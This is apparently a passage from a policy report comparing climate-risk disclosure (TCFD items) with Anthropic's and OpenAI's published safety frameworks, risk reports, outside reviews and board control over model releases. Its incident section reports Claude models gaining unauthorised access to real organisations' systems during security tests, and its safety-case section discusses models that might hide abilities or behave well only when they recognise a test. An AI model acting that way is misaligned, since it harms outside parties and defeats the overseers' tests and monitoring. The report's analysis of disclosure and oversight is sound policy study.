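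Because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, and so exempt from these filings, Strauss and colleagues wanted Congress to undo parts of a 2012 law that had made it easier for large companies to stay private. Anthropic has since gone public, so the rules now apply to it without any change in the law.

### Who would learn about a catastrophic risk

The five proposals differ most in what they would reveal about dangers to people outside the company.

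| Proposal | Main readers | What companies report on | Catastrophic risk | The future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Investors, civil society | The company | Not named, though it asks about harm to people and national security | Short, medium and long term, without scenarios |
| Witzel and Bhargava | Investors | The company and its uses of AI | Not covered | A question on resilience, without scenarios |
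| Moreira Tomei and colleagues | Investors, insurers, large customers | The company and its models | Partly, through adversarial tests and possible misuse | Stress tests, for financial stability only |
| SEC committee | Investors | The company | Not named | Nothing specific to AI |
| Strauss and colleagues | Investors | The company and AI incidents | Only if material to the company | Plans for handling failures, without scenarios |

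Strauss and colleagues chose material effects over the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, which they consider abstract and arbitrary. Courts and investors understand materiality better than capability thresholds. But if a developer found in testing that an unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the finding might never count as an incident, because no customer would have lost anything and no service would have failed.

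An unlikely disaster could still be material, because American courts weigh the probability of an event against its size. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50bn, while shareholders' expected loss is at most $10bn. They would certainly want to know about a 1% chance of losing their whole investment, but a report written for them could state their expected loss accurately and reflect only a fifth of the expected harm.

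Partnership on AI would leave much of this to other documents. An annex to its draft matches eight kinds of report to six kinds of reader. It rates financial filings as of limited use to safety researchers and system cards as one of their main sources. It rates incident reports as of limited use to investors, roughly the opposite of what Strauss and colleagues believe. Separate documents make sense, since few shareholders want to read weapons test results. But the board's role could end up in one document and the test results in another, and readers couldn't tell whether the board had seen the results.

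The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a reporting framework that directly addresses AI risk management. Saeri and colleagues call it an initial attempt to standardise such disclosures, focused on companies that develop or deploy AI. It therefore suits frontier developers better than a framework that starts from investors' losses. However, like the TCFD's recommendations, it is voluntary, and companies attest to their own answers, which no one verifies.

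None of these proposals would apply all eleven TCFD items to frontier developers' risk reports. Witzel and Bhargava's proposal is the broadest because it includes resilience, but they wrote it for companies mainly worried about losing money on AI. Anyone adapting the full list for a frontier developer would first have to decide what should be resilient. The TCFD applied resilience to the company's strategy, but a risk report would also have to cover the safeguards, because a developer's business could do very well in a future where its models became too capable for those safeguards to contain.

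## Frontier developers' safety reports set against the eleven items

The TCFD's eleven items are a useful check on what frontier developers' safety documents cover, although the developers did not write those documents with the TCFD in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe in some detail how they assess and reduce the risks from their models. However, OpenAI's governance framework does not cover how those risks could affect the company's finances, or how well its strategy would work if AI abilities grew faster than the company expects.

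### The documents

Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has required the company to publish risk reports that each cover all its deployed models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the reports come out every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long.

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three kinds of dangerous capability. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The company reports results for individual models in system cards. The comparison below does not cover Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

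### The eleven items as questions about AI

Most of the eleven items only need climate replaced with AI, but three need more thought, including those on emissions and resilience. The TCFD uses emissions to measure a company's effect on the world, and the nearest equivalents for an AI developer are the abilities it measures in its models and the incidents those models cause. Resilience has to cover the developer's safeguards as well as its strategy.

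The third is the effect on the company's finances, which is also relevant to safety. If holding back a new model for three months would cost a developer $2bn, anyone relying on its promise to hold back dangerous models would want to know that, because it shows how much pressure the developer would be under to break the promise.

The ratings in the table are interpretations made for this report. "Disclosed" means the documents answer the question with specific information. "Partly" means they answer some of it, or describe a procedure without its result. "Absent" means nothing anywhere in the documents answers it. The OpenAI ratings cover only the governance framework.

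The Anthropic column relies on the section headings of its report and policy, its published list of policy changes, and outside accounts. These sources can show that Anthropic covers a subject but not that it omits one, so the column has no "absent" ratings and leaves three items unrated. Anthropic's "disclosed" ratings are also less certain than OpenAI's.

| Item | Question for an AI developer | Anthropic's policy and risk report | OpenAI's governance framework |
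|---|---|---|---|
| Governance a | How does the board oversee the risks from its models? | Partly: a trust gets regular briefings and can request outside reviews (policy) | Partly: a board committee and a subsidiary's board see material changes to the framework |
| Governance b | Who in management assesses the risks and decides on releases? | Partly: a review before staff start using a model (report) | Partly: names an advisory group but not the final decision-maker |
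| Strategy a | Which severe harms could its models cause, and when? | Partly: three kinds, as of July 2026 (report) | Partly: four kinds, without time periods |
| Strategy b | What could these risks do to its business, plans and finances? | Not rated | Absent |
| Strategy c | Would its strategy and safeguards hold up if AI abilities took a different course? | Not rated | Absent |
| Risk management a | How does it identify and assess the risks? | Disclosed: numbered claims and the evidence for them (report) | Disclosed: threat models, tests and expert review |
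| Risk management b | How does it reduce them? | Disclosed: monitoring, isolation of models and review of their code (report) | Disclosed: conditions for release, security controls and incident response |
| Risk management c | How does this fit into company-wide risk management? | Not rated | Partly: mentions legal and compliance reviews |
| Metrics and targets a | What does it measure, and against which thresholds? | Disclosed: capability thresholds (policy and report) | Partly: tiers in words for three of the four risks |
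| Metrics and targets b | What abilities and incidents did it find? | Partly: risk ratings and incidents, with redactions (report) | Absent: results go in system cards |
| Metrics and targets c | What are its safety targets, and has it met them? | Disclosed: a roadmap of goals, with updates | Partly: deadlines for reviews, without results |

OpenAI's framework fully answers two of the eleven questions, partly answers six and leaves out three. OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy laws about harm to the public and had no reason to discuss its revenue there, so this count doesn't measure the framework's quality.

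### How the pattern differs from climate reporting

Companies reporting on climate began with numbers, and far more publish their emissions than explain how they manage climate risk. The two AI developers, by contrast, are strongest on risk management, as one might expect, since safety frameworks started as promises about procedure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

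Resilience was the least disclosed climate item, and it is also missing from OpenAI's framework. Two developers are too few to show what the whole industry does, especially since both have published more than the law required.

OpenAI's answers on risk management are specific enough to hold the company to them. It first works out how a model might contribute to severe harm, which it defines to include more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage from a single incident. It then tests the model and compares the results with a set of tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, and the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model.

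Two of OpenAI's rules deal with the limits of testing. It treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Most climate reports contain nothing as useful as a rule for how the company will act when it is uncertain about a risk.

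These rules are safety margins, though, and they don't replace scenario analysis. A margin protects against misjudging today's model, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's monitoring would still work if next year's models did the work of ten times as many staff, or what the company would do if the monitoring failed. OpenAI comes closest to addressing this when it decides that a model's risk is acceptable and records its reasons, along with the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop being valid. The framework describes this practice but doesn't give any of the conditions.

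The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment assessment. A resilience disclosure would also describe such a change and what Anthropic would do about it.

Financial effects may well appear elsewhere, such as in the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission before going public in November 2026.

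### Why capabilities are harder to report than emissions

Developers have to invent their own units of capability because they have no fixed unit like the tonne of CO2. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to fix a baseline, much as a company with a climate target picks a base year. In its second tier for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the years before AI began speeding it up.

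A fixed baseline stops the standard from drifting. If OpenAI compared each model with models already on the market, a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any single improvement looking significant.

However, a baseline can show whether models are getting closer to a threshold only if the threshold stays the same. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the April version clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and the May version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The August report then listed updated thresholds for both subjects. Each change may well have been an improvement, and Anthropic logs them publicly, but the TCFD wanted disclosures to be consistent over time.

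Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also becoming harder, and it is less clear-cut than calculating emissions from fuel bills. In February, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for AI research that the policy set at the time, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

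The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

| Search | Transcripts | Incidents known afterwards |
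|---|---|---|
| First search, disclosed in July | About 141,000 | 3 |
| Search of a set missed the first time, in August | Not given | 4 |
| Wider search, disclosed in September | About 481 million | 4 |

Anthropic found the missing set only because it was assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them. A less careful company would have reported three incidents, and a company that never searched would have reported none and looked the safest. Regulators or investors who compared developers by number of incidents would reward companies for not searching. They could avoid this by asking each developer to publish the scope of its search along with its results.

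Rates don't solve the problem either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had open internet access, an incentive to hack and no cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but that rate is low mostly because few of those transcripts gave a model any opportunity to do something similar. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

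Developers also have to decide which models to include, as companies do with the three scopes of emissions. A system card is published when a model is released, so a model still used only inside the company doesn't have one yet. The August report covers two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, and SiliconANGLE notes that Anthropic's staff already used the stronger one heavily. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and only in some cases. An AI developer's own staff are often the first to use its most capable models, so a report limited to released models could leave out the riskiest ones.

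Anthropic's report contains information that no company would publish to look good. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted an eleven-month gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists others, including agents with access to sensitive resources that ran without monitoring. By contrast, Jaworski and Sutton found almost no actual AI incidents in British annual reports.

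Within this pillar, the two companies differ most on targets. Anthropic publishes safety goals in a roadmap and has reported meeting some of them. It also disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That argument is reasonable, but a company that just wanted an easier target would also make it. Readers can at least judge for themselves, because Anthropic published the original deadline, the delay and the change.

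### What METR found behind the headings

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE attributes the change to the cybersecurity incidents. The section supporting the August rating is dozens of pages long. It would get full credit in a count like the TCFD's for explaining how Anthropic identifies and manages the risk.

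In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

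Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and suppose the developer's methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. How much the reader should learn from a "low" rating depends on how often the same methods would fail to detect a high risk and rate it "low" too.

| Chance of a "low" rating when the risk is high | Reader's remaining estimate that the risk is high |
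|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 8.6% |

With the weakest methods, reading the whole report should leave a reader barely more reassured than before. The report could have the same headings, length and rating in all three cases, and someone counting disclosures would not notice the difference.

The reason the risk is low also matters. Good safeguards might keep working for the next model, but limited capabilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic was already using two such models internally. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the rating applies to July 2026 and could go out of date very quickly.

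The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

METR has also twice reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research, the risk that AI speeds up AI development so much that people can no longer manage it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the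 company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reported that they had not, though with less confidence than before.

In both August sections, METR largely accepted the headline rating but disputed part of the basis for it. Someone who read only the public report would have had trouble finding either problem.

Outsiders still can't see everything METR saw. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have for withholding a carbon price assumption, because publishing the evidence could itself increase the risk. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers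 can see roughly how much of the case they have to take on trust.

Anthropic has gone further than the TCFD asked by allowing any outside review. However, METR can't audit a risk report the way an accountant audits emissions. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, publishing the evidence matters more than having someone certify the conclusion.

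### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both draw on the companies' own work. GovAI describes the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. This resembles how the ISSB turned the TCFD's voluntary items into a standard, except that the AI companies wrote the first version individually rather than as a group.

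OpenAI's governance framework sets out what the company does to comply with each.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | A framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | A safety and security framework, with a public summary |
| For each model | A transparency report | A model report, which OpenAI reconsiders every six months for its most capable models |
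| If the risk changes | No separate procedure described | A new assessment and, if needed, an updated report |
| Who is responsible | The operating company, OpenAI OpCo | OpenAI Ireland, whose board oversees the risk |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year, with a plan to fix any breach |

OpenAI also reports serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. In the TCFD's terms, these duties mostly cover risk management, with some governance and metrics. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and left out financial effects and resilience, so it evidently does not think either regime requires it to publish them. The EU's rule on updating model reports comes closest to covering resilience. But it applies after something has undermined the case for a model's safety, whereas a company doing scenario analysis would consider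 beforehand what could undermine it.

The laws have also given developers a reason to split their documents, and Anthropic, too, has a compliance framework separate from its main policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company would probably aim lower if all its ambitions were legally binding. But readers then have to work out which promises a regulator could enforce and which the company could drop in its next revision. Companies reporting on climate have responded to legal risk similarly, by changing "targets" to "ambitions".

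### Headings or an argument?

Some AI safety researchers would replace the eleven headings with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes Anthropic's 2025 pilot report as the first example of a developer making something like a safety case for a model.

The misalignment section of the August report follows this approach. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about. It then lists the argument's limitations and gives an overall rating. It also includes its model Claude's review of the assessment.

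An argument exposes weaknesses that a description would hide. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that severe misalignment which is present across a model's behaviour, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". It supports this with four smaller claims:

1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely.
2. Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
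3. The training that these particular models received makes it somewhat unlikely.
4. The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

None of the four lines of evidence is as strong as the conclusion, and how well they support it together depends on how independent they are. Suppose each would miss the problem 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all four would miss it only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the time. If they all share a weakness, they could miss it together up to 30% of the time. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic includes in its own list of limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass several of these checks despite the problem.

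A paragraph under "how the company assesses risk" could mention all four kinds of evidence without prompting anyone to ask this. That is a serious weakness of the TCFD's structure, which asks a company to describe its process but does not require it to state a conclusion and show that the process supports it.

But an argument that a model is safe doesn't naturally cover the developer's finances, and it can easily leave out whether the board has read it. Each developer will also build its argument differently, which makes comparison hard. Even within one report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic set out its argument on misalignment more formally than its arguments on automated research and on biological and chemical weapons.

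Someone who wants to compare developers can instead ask them all the same question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, for one danger, AI agents operating outside their developer's control. This comparison is fairer than one drawn from four reports with different dates and definitions, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

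A developer could write its risk report as a safety case and add a one-page index showing where it answers each of the eleven questions. Experts would check the argument, and investors and regulators would look for blanks in the index. The index would take little work to produce, and a blank beside "resilience" would be much easier to notice than the topic's absence from a 186-page report.

The argument could help fill that blank. If OpenAI published the conditions it already records when it accepts a model's risk, readers would know which developments to watch for and could ask what the company plans to do when one happens.

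## What disclosure of board oversight reveals, in climate and in AI

Disclosures about board oversight usually show who is responsible for monitoring a risk, but rarely whether the board has changed a decision because of it. This matters for AI because a developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model means little unless someone can make the company keep it. Recent documents reveal a fair amount about who formally has that power at Anthropic and OpenAI, but much less about whether anyone could use it when a delay would be expensive.

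### What the two governance items ask for

In its guidance on the first governance item, the TCFD suggests that companies cover three subjects:

- how, and how often, the board or its committees (such as audit or risk) hear about climate issues;
- whether they consider these issues when they guide strategy, approve budgets and business plans, set performance objectives, and oversee large investments, acquisitions and sales;
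- how the board follows progress against climate goals and targets.

The second item is about management. A company should consider saying whether it has given climate duties to particular managers or committees, whether they report to the board, and whether their job is to assess the risks, manage them or both. It should also describe the organizational structure around them and how managers learn about and keep track of climate issues.

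Suppose the cement maker reports that its risk committee gets a paper on carbon prices every quarter, and that in March the board rejected a plan to extend the life of the old kilns because it would lose money at any carbon price above $60. It adds that the chief operating officer is responsible for the refit. A competitor reports that its board "considers climate-related issues when reviewing strategy and budgets" and that a senior committee monitors them. Both companies respond to the guidance, but only the first gives investors specific details they could ask about at the next annual meeting.

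The guidance makes the second kind of answer easy because several of its points begin with "whether", so a company can simply say yes. The TCFD left the governance guidance unchanged in 2021, when it asked for more detail on strategy and metrics. Under the ISSB's climate standard, IFRS S2, companies must also explain how the board makes sure it has the right skills, whether it has considered trade-offs, and whether executives' pay depends on climate targets.

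### A good disclosure and its limits

The *TCFD Good Practice Handbook* (2021) from CDSB, a group of business and environmental organisations, cites the reinsurer Swiss Re as an example of good governance disclosure. Swiss Re gives climate duties to four board committees. One monitors the company's strategic priorities, one sets pay criteria that include climate, one reviews risk limits and major exposures, and one oversees investments. Below the board, the chief risk officer chairs a sustainability council that advises the executive committee.

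Swiss Re's disclosure is much better than most companies'. A shareholder who thinks Swiss Re is underestimating flood losses knows which committee to ask. But Swiss Re says the investment committee receives "regular updates", which could mean every month or once a year. A description of the structure also can't show whether any committee has ever turned down an investment or lowered a risk limit because of climate change.

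The link between executive pay and climate targets is similarly hard to interpret without numbers. An executive might have a possible bonus of $4m, of which 10% depends on climate targets and 60% on profit. Missing every climate target would cost the executive $400,000, while missing the profit target would cost $2.4m. The company could truthfully say that it ties pay to climate, but the executive would still have a strong reason to put profit first when the two conflict.

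### Do boards act on what they say they oversee?

One way to test a claim of oversight is to look for its effects elsewhere in the company's reports. If a board really weighs climate when it approves budgets, the company's financial planning and accounts should show some trace of it. According to CDSB, the ratings firm Vigeo Eiris found in 2020 that 6% of the companies it analysed reported factoring climate change into financial planning. CDSB also cites the TCFD's 2021 status report, which found that 25% of companies disclosed board oversight. (The TCFD's later count, which used different software, put the figure at 39% for 2020.) The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large with either TCFD figure.

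In 2021, the think tank Carbon Tracker reviewed the financial statements of more than 100 listed companies with high emissions and found no examples of good practice in how they dealt with climate. For 72% of the companies, it had significant concerns about whether the accounts were consistent with what the company said elsewhere. A company might, for example, describe a board committed to net zero while valuing its coal plants as if they would run for decades. Some of these boards may have discussed climate seriously and decided that it did not affect that year's accounts, but it would be surprising if most had, since these were the companies with the most to lose.

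Studies of how boards are organised can't settle the matter, because they mostly find correlations. Demers and her co-authors, for example, found a link between sustainability committees and climate disclosure, but a company might have set up the committee and written the report because it already cared about climate.

The same problem affects a study of CDP respondents that covers 10,175 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). It links gender diversity at several levels of the company, not just the board, to the use of scenario analysis. Including other levels is sensible because directors seldom do the analysis themselves. But companies with more women in senior jobs may also be larger, better managed or based in countries with stricter reporting rules. The large sample doesn't help much with this, since a company that answers CDP for five years contributes five firm-years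 with largely the same management. The association therefore doesn't establish that appointing a more diverse board would by itself make a company test its strategy.

Directors' climate expertise is hard to judge for a similar reason. Anyone can check the qualifications a company lists for a director, but a well-qualified director who receives only a short summary once a year will not catch many problems.

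### Why the same text fits any company

Nearly every large company already has a board, an audit or risk committee, and managers who report to them. It can fill in the governance items by adding a subject to an existing committee's duties and describing the result. For example, a company might write, "The risk committee receives regular updates on climate change and oversees management's response." This sentence would be just as believable with "cybersecurity" or "artificial intelligence" in place of "climate change", so it contains almost no information about climate beyond the fact that the company mentioned it.

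More companies disclose board oversight (55% in the IFRS Foundation's 2023 sample) than management's role (34%), even though managers do most of the work. This may be because a sentence about the board is easy to write, while describing management's role usually means naming positions and reporting lines. CDSB cites a review by EY, which found that the quality of climate disclosures lagged well behind their coverage and that companies were drifting towards a "tick-box" approach.

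Most large companies have not reached even that stage for AI. According to the SEC advisory committee, 60% of S&P 500 companies see AI as a material risk and 15% disclose board oversight of it. If both figures cover the same set of companies, at most a quarter of those that see AI as a material risk disclose board oversight of it. That share will probably rise quickly, because a sentence like the one above is easy to write, so a rise would be weak evidence that boards are paying more attention.

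### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's governance is unusually well documented, mainly because the company had to publish its arrangements before selling shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

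Neither of these powers lets the trust stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so its influence comes mainly through the directors it chooses and the advice it gives. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans to develop or deploy models. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes an exception. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risks other developers already create.

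The exception is well chosen, because "others will do it anyway" is the argument that would most tempt a company under competitive pressure. But management presumably makes the first judgment about whether a case relies "heavily" on that argument, and a case could mention competitors without meeting that threshold.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust had elected both, which gives the committee some distance from management. Sharma reports that, according to the filing, the committee helps oversee model safety, and assessments may lead the company to delay, restrict or withhold a model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026),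 the law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

Formal control can also be weaker than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, works out who held each of the seven board seats in early October. The trust was entitled to fill four, but one was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. A disclosure that "an independent trust elects a majority of the board" would therefore have described the trust's rights accurately, even though the trust's directors could not have outvoted the chief executive's side.

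Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body", and that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. Outside shareholders can do little about this. According to Sharma, an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement in court only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keeps it throughout the case. If every share carried a vote, a 10% stake would have cost $150bn at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. Anthropic's non-voting shares reduce that figure, but few investors could afford it either way.

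Outsiders know about the 10% rule only because securities law required Anthropic to file the trust agreement. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed. Anthropic's voluntary description, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explained the trust's purpose and its growing power over board seats, but not the terms that limit who can enforce the agreement. This is a good argument for requiring companies to publish the underlying documents as well as a description of them.

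### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and the listed companies

OpenAI has a clearer outside veto. Since October 2025, its commercial business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director. According to Stokel-Walker, an agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Ordinarily, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a model after an internal advisory group has assessed the risks.

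| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, on risk assessments and the plans that follow | Chief executive or a designated alternative |
| Who else must approve | Board and trust, if the case relies heavily on risks from other developers | No one named, though an advisory group makes recommendations |
| Who can stop a release from outside management | No explicit rule in the listing prospectus, according to Frazier | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
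| Who chooses the directors | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders' votes normally decide the rest | The foundation chooses all of them |

The main doubt about OpenAI's arrangement is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

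OpenAI's history is a reason not to assume that a board's legal powers will be effective in practice. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Most of the staff and several large investors objected, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board blocked a model. But a governance disclosure written the week before would have correctly stated that the board could dismiss the chief executive, and readers would have badly overestimated how much control that gave the board.

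Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have long been listed in the United States, so their proxy statements, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting, must describe the board's role in overseeing risk. The rule covers risk in general, so a company can comply by naming the committee that deals with AI, without explaining who can stop the release of a model. The SEC's advisory committee proposed a separate disclosure on AI oversight, but its proposal did not cover releases either.

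### Questions that would separate real from nominal oversight

Sharma suggests three tests of a board's authority over AI: whether someone can impose a pause, whether the company has the money to sustain it, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. The table turns these into questions, adds some about what the board has done, and gives invented answers.

| Question | An answer any developer could give | An answer that would inform a reader |
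|---|---|---|
| What did the board see before the last major release? | "The board receives regular safety briefings." | The committee had the full risk assessment, including the outside review, ten days before release. |
| Which decisions did it change? | "Safety informs all our decisions." | It delayed one model by three weeks and removed one feature. |
| Who disagreed, and where is that recorded? | "We encourage open debate." | The head of security objected to one release. The minutes record the objection and the reasons for overruling it. |
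| Who can stop a release if the chief executive objects? | "The board has ultimate oversight." | Two committee members can impose a 30-day pause. |
| Could the company afford a delay? | "We are financially strong." | A 90-day delay would cost $2bn, and the budget allows for one. |
| What happens if managers skip a step? | "We take compliance seriously." | They lose their bonus for the year, and the board publishes the breach. |

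Sharma suggests that the finance chief model the effect of a 90-day delay on computing bills, customer contracts, cash and executives' pay before the board approves a launch. This is a small resilience disclosure, and it tests the promise that matters most. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), says the real test of a public benefit company comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

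The answer to the question about changed decisions can be hard to interpret, because a board that never intervenes may be passive or may have managers who don't bring it bad proposals. Suppose an attentive board would change one release in ten. It would still have a 35% chance of changing none of the first ten (0.9¹⁰), so a year with ten releases and no changes would reveal little. The chance of changing none of 30 is about 4%, and by then a reader could reasonably start to wonder whether the board is passive. This calculation unrealistically assumes that each release is equally likely to need changing, but it shows why companies would have to answer the question every year for the answers to be useful.

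Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company says is the first in an annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic could start there, with the trust listing the risk reports that management asked it to approve and what it decided.

### The case against publishing more

The best objection is that publicity would change what boards do. If a director's recorded dissent could appear in the next annual report and then in a lawsuit, directors might raise their doubts in private, and the minutes would become less useful to everyone, including regulators.

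Companies could also manipulate the answers. If investors began to admire developers that delay models, a developer could announce a release date it never expected to meet and present the delay as caution. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce worried that questions about board oversight would lead companies to create superfluous oversight functions, and she could fairly object that more detailed questions might lead them to create more elaborate ones.

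Some of the details are also sensitive. If a developer disclosed that its board had held back a model because of the model's hacking ability, competitors would learn roughly how capable it was, and an account of the safeguards the board found inadequate could help attackers. A developer may not want to reveal how long a pause it could afford, since customers and lenders would draw conclusions from that.

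These objections apply much less to publishing totals than to publishing minutes. A developer could report each year how many releases its board had reviewed, delayed, changed or approved over a recorded objection, without naming the models or the people. It could give the details to an outside evaluator or a regulator, who could check the totals. Directors would still have some reason to keep their objections off the record, but less than if the developer published their names.

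## Climate transition plans compared with published AI safety plans

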